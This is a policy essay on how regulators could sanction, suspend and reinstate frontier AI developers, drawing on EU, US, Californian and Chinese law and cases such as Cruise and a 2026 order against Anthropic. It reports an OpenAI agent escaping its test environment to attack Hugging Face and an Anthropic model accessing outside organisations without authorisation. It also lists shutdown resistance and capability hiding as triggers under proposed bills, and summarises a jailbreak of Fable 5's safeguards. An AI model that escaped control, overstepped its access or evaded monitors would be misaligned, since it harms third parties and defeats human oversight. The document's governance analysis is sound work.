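Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to combine mild and severe sanctions, which arranges them in a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then a criminal penalty, and finally suspends or revokes the licence. It moves back down the pyramid when the company starts to cooperate.

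Regulators have reason to start with persuasion. It takes few resources, and many companies break rules through ignorance or carelessness and will correct the problem once someone explains it. Treating them all as criminals would also lead well-meaning managers to hide things and call their lawyers.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the threat of a severe sanction makes milder ones work. A company listens to advice because it knows it could eventually lose its licence if it refuses. But they also argue that a regulator whose only sanction is revocation will hardly ever use it, so the regulator needs intermediate sanctions to make the threat credible.

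Suppose a company that keeps refusing to comply would go through four escalations before losing its licence. If it expects the regulator to take each step with a probability of 80%, it faces a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching revocation. If it expects 50%, the chance is 6%. A regulator that often hesitates at the middle steps therefore loses most of the deterrent effect of revocation, even if it would never hesitate at the last step.

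The claim about the severe last resort is hard to test, because a perfectly effective threat would never be carried out. Rare revocations could mean that the threat works or that nobody believes it. One way to tell is to check whether companies improved after receiving warnings and lighter penalties, as they should have if the threat were working. In the nursing home programme, 96 of the 429 homes that entered and left during the decade stayed for more than two years, which suggests that many didn't take the threat very seriously.

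Braithwaite's own research suggests that harsher penalties may not improve compliance. He and Toni Makkai surveyed the managers of 410 Australian nursing homes for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). Managers who expected harsher penalties did not run more compliant homes. The perceived chance that inspectors would detect a violation had some effect, which fits the research on ordinary crime.

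CMS did not really follow the theory, so none of this refutes it. It skipped required escalations and seldom used the middle of the pyramid. The FAA did use the middle, and Boeing's results eventually improved enough for the FAA to relax. That is encouraging, but from a single case we can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of two crashes, heavy financial losses and new management.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raise a more serious problem in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). When a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator can't safely start with its mildest response and escalate from there. This seems right for the worst risks from frontier AI. A licensing body could reasonably begin with a letter if a developer filed a report late, but not if a developer had lost control of a dangerous model.

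### Settlements and monitors

After Andersen, American prosecutors began routinely using agreements like Boeing's to deal with large companies. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no way of measuring how far the agreements reduced corporate crime.

The most quoted figure on repeat offending comes from Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, who said in October 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is another backward-looking share, so it doesn't show how many companies reoffend after settling. A company with 100,000 employees also isn't comparable to one doctor, because somebody in it will probably break the law in any given decade, and a second case may involve a different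 country and an unrelated crime.

Prosecutors have occasionally been firm with companies that break their agreements. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, settled bribery charges in 2019, failed to hand over information it had promised, and in 2023 pleaded guilty and paid about $207 million more. Boeing's breach ended without a conviction, so a company could not easily predict from these two cases what would happen if it broke its own agreement.

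Monitors are supposed to reduce the need to trust the company, but Brandon Garrett found in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that only about a quarter of the agreements made between 2001 and 2012 required one. The company usually pays the monitor and often proposes the candidates. The public may never see what the monitor finds. HSBC, a bank that admitted failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money, had a monitor for five years from 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the monitor's report could stay secret.

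The strongest evidence that independence matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid more for accurate reports.

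Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging a company's culture. But the result is a strong argument against letting a company choose and pay its own monitor, as Boeing now does with its consultant. For an AI developer, the licensing body could pick the testers from a pool, pay them from a levy on all developers, and have a second team rerun some of the tests.

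### Partial sanctions

Regulators of large companies mostly use sanctions that hurt the company while leaving existing customers with a service.

A cap on growth is one of the most practical sanctions. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the roughly $2 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The restriction lasted until June 2025. A cap costs a company more the longer it lasts, which gives the company a continuing reason to fix the problem, and the regulator does not have to cut off existing customers. But a cap does nothing about a product already in use. The FAA's limit on Boeing's production slowed the supply of new aircraft, but the agency had to ground existing ones separately.

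Regulators can also stop a company from taking on new business. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months, because it had gone into business with a company it was auditing. The firm kept its existing clients and stayed in business. CMS can refuse to pay for a nursing home's new residents, which cuts the home's income without forcing current residents to move. Such refusals made up 19% of the penalties in the Special Focus Facility programme.

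Taking away delegated powers, as the FAA did, suits a company that has misled its regulator, because the regulator then does the inspections itself instead of relying on the company's word. This works only if the regulator has enough skilled inspectors.

Replacing managers deals more directly with the people responsible. The Federal Reserve announced Wells Fargo's cap together with the replacement of four board members. CMS can install a temporary manager with power to hire, dismiss and spend, but it did so at only three nursing homes in ten years, partly because it could not find qualified people. Finding someone to run a frontier AI developer at short notice would be harder still. Since 2016 the UK has required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of what they are responsible for. This makes it harder for managers to blame one another afterwards, and a regulator can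 pursue a manager who has since moved to another bank.

If the company can't safely continue, a regulator may be able to take over its clients. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, can close a firm, seize its files and client money, and arrange for other solicitors to receive urgent cases. It did this to Axiom Ince, a firm with about 1,400 staff, in October 2023 after around £64 million of clients' money went missing. American bank regulators are faster. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and by Monday its depositors could use their accounts at a temporary replacement bank.

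Such takeovers limit the damage after a failure. They also make the regulator's threat to close a company more believable, because a regulator that can keep customers served has less reason to spare the company. Large banks have to prepare plans for their own failure partly for this reason. An AI developer's customers would be harder to transfer, because another company would have to offer a good enough substitute or run the suspended model itself, which might be what the regulator wanted to stop.

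## Legal powers to stop an AI developer, in force and proposed

A government needs legal authority to cap an AI developer's growth, supervise it or shut it down. Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. Both can sometimes stop a model already in use, but this is more like recalling a product than revoking a doctor's licence.

The difference between licensing and recall powers matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A licensing body can withhold permission until the developer has shown that the model is safe, whereas an authority that can only order a recall has to notice a problem, gather evidence and decide to act while the model stays on sale.

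### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about such a model but doesn't need the Commission's approval. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

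Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it

Withdrawal normally means stopping further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. A developer that ignores a "request" can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

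The only test for the third measure is the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". This gives the Commission wide discretion, but it also lets a developer that has lost its European market argue in the EU courts that a milder measure would have been enough.

The European Commission would normally take other steps before stopping an AI developer. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it test the model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. It may also open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the developer then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action, an arrangement quite close to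 probation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators can demand access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and to anything else the developer's own employees can use. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests to the developer. Developers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before they can be fined. The European Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

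The regulation also creates a form of interim suspension. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning the evidence at first sight points to a violation. The article that grants this power sets no time limit, whereas UK medical tribunals must regularly review their interim orders. A developer might argue that the AI Act never mentions this power and that the Commission gave it to itself in a procedural regulation. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request a withdrawal, and that an early, temporary withdrawal is a smaller step than that.

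Under the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product enforcement. These include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. But Article 93 sets no procedure for putting a withdrawn model back on the market, so a developer would have to negotiate its return or go to court.

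### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

The matter became more urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first such statement made in connection with specific incidents.

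By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Its formal requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had requested information and mentioned recall, but had not withdrawn a model.

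The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in real-world conditions. A developer could answer that it never meant to run a real-world test. If the developer is right, the EU may be unable to act on a model that escapes before release, even though it can recall one that causes trouble for customers.

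Like medical boards, the EU AI Office has a staffing problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### American export controls

The US government's strongest power to stop a model at short notice comes from export controls, which were written for other purposes. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain goods, software and technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, as can posting non-public data online. The department can also tell a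 single company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular activity now needs a licence.

The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Such controls can restrict foreign access to a model, and a frontier developer has customers around the world and foreign engineers on its staff. If it can't reliably tell who is foreign, the restriction may force it to shut off the model for everyone.

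These controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, so they are of little use against an open-weight model that is already public. A developer could also argue that answering a foreign customer's question exports nothing, since the model never leaves the company's servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

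The government can move quickly partly because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Commerce Department doesn't have to consult the public before it imposes a control. A company also can't sue under the Act to have a judge review whether a decision was arbitrary. It can still bring constitutional claims, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

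The exemption allows faster action, which is valuable if a model really is dangerous, but it also removes most of the checks that would catch a mistake or a politically motivated decision.

The Defense Production Act, a more remote possibility, gives the President power to allocate materials and facilities for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the government could in theory use this power to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its licensing requirements, but thinks this unlikely because nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also lapses unless Congress renews it, and the version the institute examined ran only to September 2025.

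### The usual protection for a federal licence

Holders of most federal licences are better protected than exporters. Before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)) normally requires it to tell the holder in writing what conduct is at issue and give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. "Licence" here includes approvals, registrations and other forms of permission.

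There are two exceptions. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

If Congress created an ordinary licence for frontier developers, section 558(c) would often let a developer keep its licence after a first mistake. The exceptions for wilful conduct and threats to public safety should cover the worst cases, such as a developer that fakes test results or a model that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that carelessly missed a test, with no sign of danger, would probably get a second chance, which seems about right.

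Under section 558(c), if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence stays valid until the agency has decided. Short licences therefore give a regulator less control than they appear to, because a delay by the agency would not make a licence lapse.

Export controls are also exempt from section 558(c), so a developer has none of these protections against them. Even without the exemption, requiring a company to get a licence for the first time does not take away one it already had.

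### The executive order and the Accord

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published that October, argues that the result is licensing in practice, because the government has also forced one developer to withdraw models and asked another to limit a release.

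That description fairly captures the pressure on companies, but with a real licence they would also know what they had to do to keep it and could demand reasons if they lost it. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and a developer that doesn't know the standard can't show that it has met it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

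The government can't revoke anything if a company breaks these promises. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public commitment as consumer deception, and the Institute for Law & AI lists the commission's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing authorities. But this would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous model.

### Fines in California and registration in China

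California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in roughly every ten minutes. The law does not let the state suspend a model. New York's RAISE Act also relies on fines. These laws may still be useful because a body with stronger powers could act on the information they produce.

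China's rules come closest to a licensing system. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register if they could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials test a model's answers before they accept the registration, so in practice the developer needs permission to launch. The authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, and they can block foreign services that break the rules.

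Political content is a large part of what Chinese officials check. The measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they could fail to cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory, as might the EU's AI Act.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly and then had to justify any ban in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that requiring a licence to export encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The full court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again.

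Courts have not settled whether an AI model is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Other courts have given the government more freedom to regulate what software does than what it expresses. On that reasoning, the government would have a fairly strong case if it restricted a model for its ability to break into computer networks. Its case would be weaker if it objected to opinions in the model's output, or wanted to stop researchers from publishing how they built the model.

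The second problem is legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic and political importance. Licensing the whole frontier AI industry under existing export or defence law would be vulnerable to that argument. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. An order covering one model on specific security grounds should be easier to defend.

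A developer has no constitutional right to release whatever model it likes, but it may have a right to fair treatment. If a law entitled any company that met certain conditions to a licence, a developer holding one would probably have the same right to due process as a suspended doctor. Its claim would be weaker if the law left the decision entirely to officials. A regulator that demanded weights and test methods would also have to protect them, because trade secrets count as property and the government could owe compensation for careless disclosure.

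### Earlier proposals for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licences. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier models, and suggested that governments might also require a licence to deploy or even develop them.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described a system of separate licences for the computing hardware, the training and the deployment of a model. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A licence for deployment alone would come too late if someone stole the model during training. Separate licences would also allow more precise sanctions. A regulator could stop a developer from selling a model while letting the developer continue the work needed to fix it.

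Smith acknowledged that the tests such licences would depend on were still immature. He also thought speed might be a licensing body's most important quality, but professional discipline has tended to be slow.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would use licences to control training and large computing clusters, as part of an effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Since the aim would be to keep developers from building the most dangerous systems at all, offering them a route to reinstatement would defeat the purpose.

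In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The private body could withdraw that protection if the developer broke its rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Losing certification would be expensive, but the developer could keep operating. A certifier could therefore impose the sanction without cutting off any customers, but could not use it to stop a dangerous model.

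In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, rather than individual models above a certain size. Poor security or internal use of AI can be dangerous before a company releases anything, and a rule based on training size may miss models that gain their abilities in other ways. Regulating companies also makes it harder to escape a sanction by renaming a model, but suspending a whole company does more damage than suspending one product.

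### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, draws on both of Ball's ideas. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other representatives on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license auditors, called independent verification organisations, rather than developers. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to file an annual disclosure statement and pay a fee, but the Commerce Department would have no power to reject a properly completed statement. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed auditor.

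An auditor would assess the developer at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not soften it first. The auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the auditor a good reason to report problems. But developers would choose their own auditors, which is the weakness that the pollution experiment in Gujarat exposed. And if only two or three firms could do the work, revoking one firm's licence would be as unattractive as closing another big accounting firm.

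The power to stop a developer is in section 8. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. The steps are:

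1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before then.
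4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding, on current facts, each time.

Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those criteria were met or the danger had passed, and decide any application to lift it within 14 days. Under this bill the government would have to keep proving that the model was dangerous, whereas a disbarred lawyer has to prove that they are fit to return. That is generous to developers, but it suits a power that requires no proof of wrongdoing, and it prevents an emergency order from becoming permanent through neglect.

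To prevent evasion, an order under the bill would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so some might pay the fine and carry on. However, individuals who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

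One weakness is that the hearing would take place inside the department that issued the order. No court could review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken one could keep a model offline for 45 days. Another weakness is that lying to the regulator would lead to fines of up to $1 million a day, but not to suspension unless a catastrophe was also imminent. Congress could reasonably make false reporting a separate ground for suspension, as it is for doctors and lawyers.

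Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the government from using export controls to avoid the hearing. The government could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a rival country, and a developer might have to sue to find out the actual reason. The bill would also override state laws on the subjects that SB 53 covers.

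### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced a simpler bill on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system that used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system running and shut it down completely. Any licensing scheme would need this requirement, because a developer without these abilities couldn't carry out an order to stop.

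The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, escaping control, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

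This bill has two large gaps. The Secretary could act only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would allow action on a risk. A shutdown order would also have no expiry date or stated conditions for lifting it, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no clear way to regain its permission.

| Power or proposal | What it covers | Who decides | What triggers a stop | How permission returns |
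|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 93, in force | A general-purpose model | European Commission | A violation or a systemic risk | No set procedure |
| US export controls, in force | Exports, including some foreign access | Commerce Department | A security or foreign policy concern | The department grants a licence or lifts the control |
| Ball's certification, proposed | Developers that opt in | A licensed private body | Breaking that body's rules | The developer regains certification |
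| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developing, releasing or using a frontier model | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses, or the developer meets its criteria |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | A large commercial AI system | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | No expiry or stated criteria |

The two bills would also treat the summer's escapes differently. Lieu's bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could raise the same defence as in Europe over the Hugging Face attack. However, an agent that has left the test environment is arguably no longer in a test. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use. A government would need that wider power to stop a model before it reaches the public.

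Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

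## AI products that were suspended and later restored

Governments have stopped several AI products under existing laws on road safety, exports and privacy. Most of those products came back within weeks, usually after the company promised changes. Cruise, however, got its cars back on the road only with people at the wheel.

### Cruise in California

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judged whether the cars could safely drive themselves, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated the passenger service. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting driverless services expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission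 let Cruise sell driverless rides around the clock anyway. The following week one of the cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

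Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what Cruise had disclosed. The DMV said the video it saw the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over poor internet connections, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed weak leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. This account is believable, even though Cruise paid for the investigation. It is also more worrying than a lie by one employee, because dismissing one person wouldn't have fixed the problem.

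The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four regulations, which amount to accusations that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise had five days to appeal but instead stopped its driverless cars across the country.

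The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for applying to get its permits back, and said it would not approve an application until the company had completed them to the DMV's satisfaction. Unlike a UK doctor struck off the register, Cruise could still gather evidence of improvement, because it was allowed to test cars with a safety driver.

Cruise dealt with the software within about five weeks, recalling 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Regaining regulators' trust took much longer. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Three penalties followed in 2024, all for what Cruise had told officials or left out:

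- $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission in June
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator in September, for incomplete crash reports
- a $500,000 criminal fine in November, for a false report to federal investigators, as part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement

The fines total about $2.1 million, which can hardly have mattered to GM, since it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. Going more than a year without driverless service must have hurt it much more.

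In 2024 Cruise resumed driving with people at the wheel, first in Phoenix and later in two California cities. In December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need to compete. Cruise had never regained its driverless permits. The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision, but GM might have given up on such an expensive business anyway.

California has since looked for sanctions short of a full suspension. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has also allowed police to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

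Such limits are the middle steps that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to have. They would suit a company whose cars keep blocking fire engines. They would be less useful against a company that officials don't believe, because officials would need its crash reports to tell whether the limits were working.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold back the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

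In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

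The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, according to Digital Applied (2026). Transformer argues that the government wanted to block the public release altogether and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which supports this reading.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Medical boards also usually act on complaints, but this one came from experts. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, but also develops competing models.

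Accounts of the bypass differ. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, describes reports that it opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security and that the White House worried about China's access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit, so by this account the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities.

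Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence. Based on the public evidence, shutting off the model seems disproportionate, though officials may have known something they couldn't publish.

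Anthropic had no chance to respond before the order took effect, but it negotiated with officials for two weeks afterwards. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to:

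- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard

It isn't clear how far the government made these promises a condition of the models' return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds like licensing, but Anthropic's list includes no penalty for breaking the promises, whereas a doctor who breaches signed undertakings can face a tribunal.

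Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 more narrowly than to Fable 5. When the export controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners could regain access. An informal restriction had replaced the formal one. Informal restrictions are harder to challenge because there is no order to appeal.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access without warning. Its other models kept working, so most users could switch to an older one. Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost what Anthropic considered the best model available for finding vulnerabilities. Some of the inconvenience has outlasted the suspension, even if the original bypass was harmless. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model,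 Opus 4.8.

The order soon affected OpenAI too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. On 29 June the model was still waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI initially complied with the request. It had just seen Anthropic go ahead with a release that officials opposed and lose both models three days later. This looks like general deterrence, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons to wait. It is also evidence only that a developer will obey officials after seeing a rival punished, not that it will build safer models.

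Anthropic and Transformer both think the government should be able to block dangerous models, but they object to how it used that power here, after release and without a published standard or a formal test. The dispute ended quickly, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could have taken up to 30 days just to hold a hearing and decide. But Anthropic had no right to a quick resolution, and the order had no expiry date if the talks failed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

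### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI voluntarily stopped its own training twice in 2026. The first time was after one of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It also set a rule that, after one of the most urgent alerts about a model's behaviour, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

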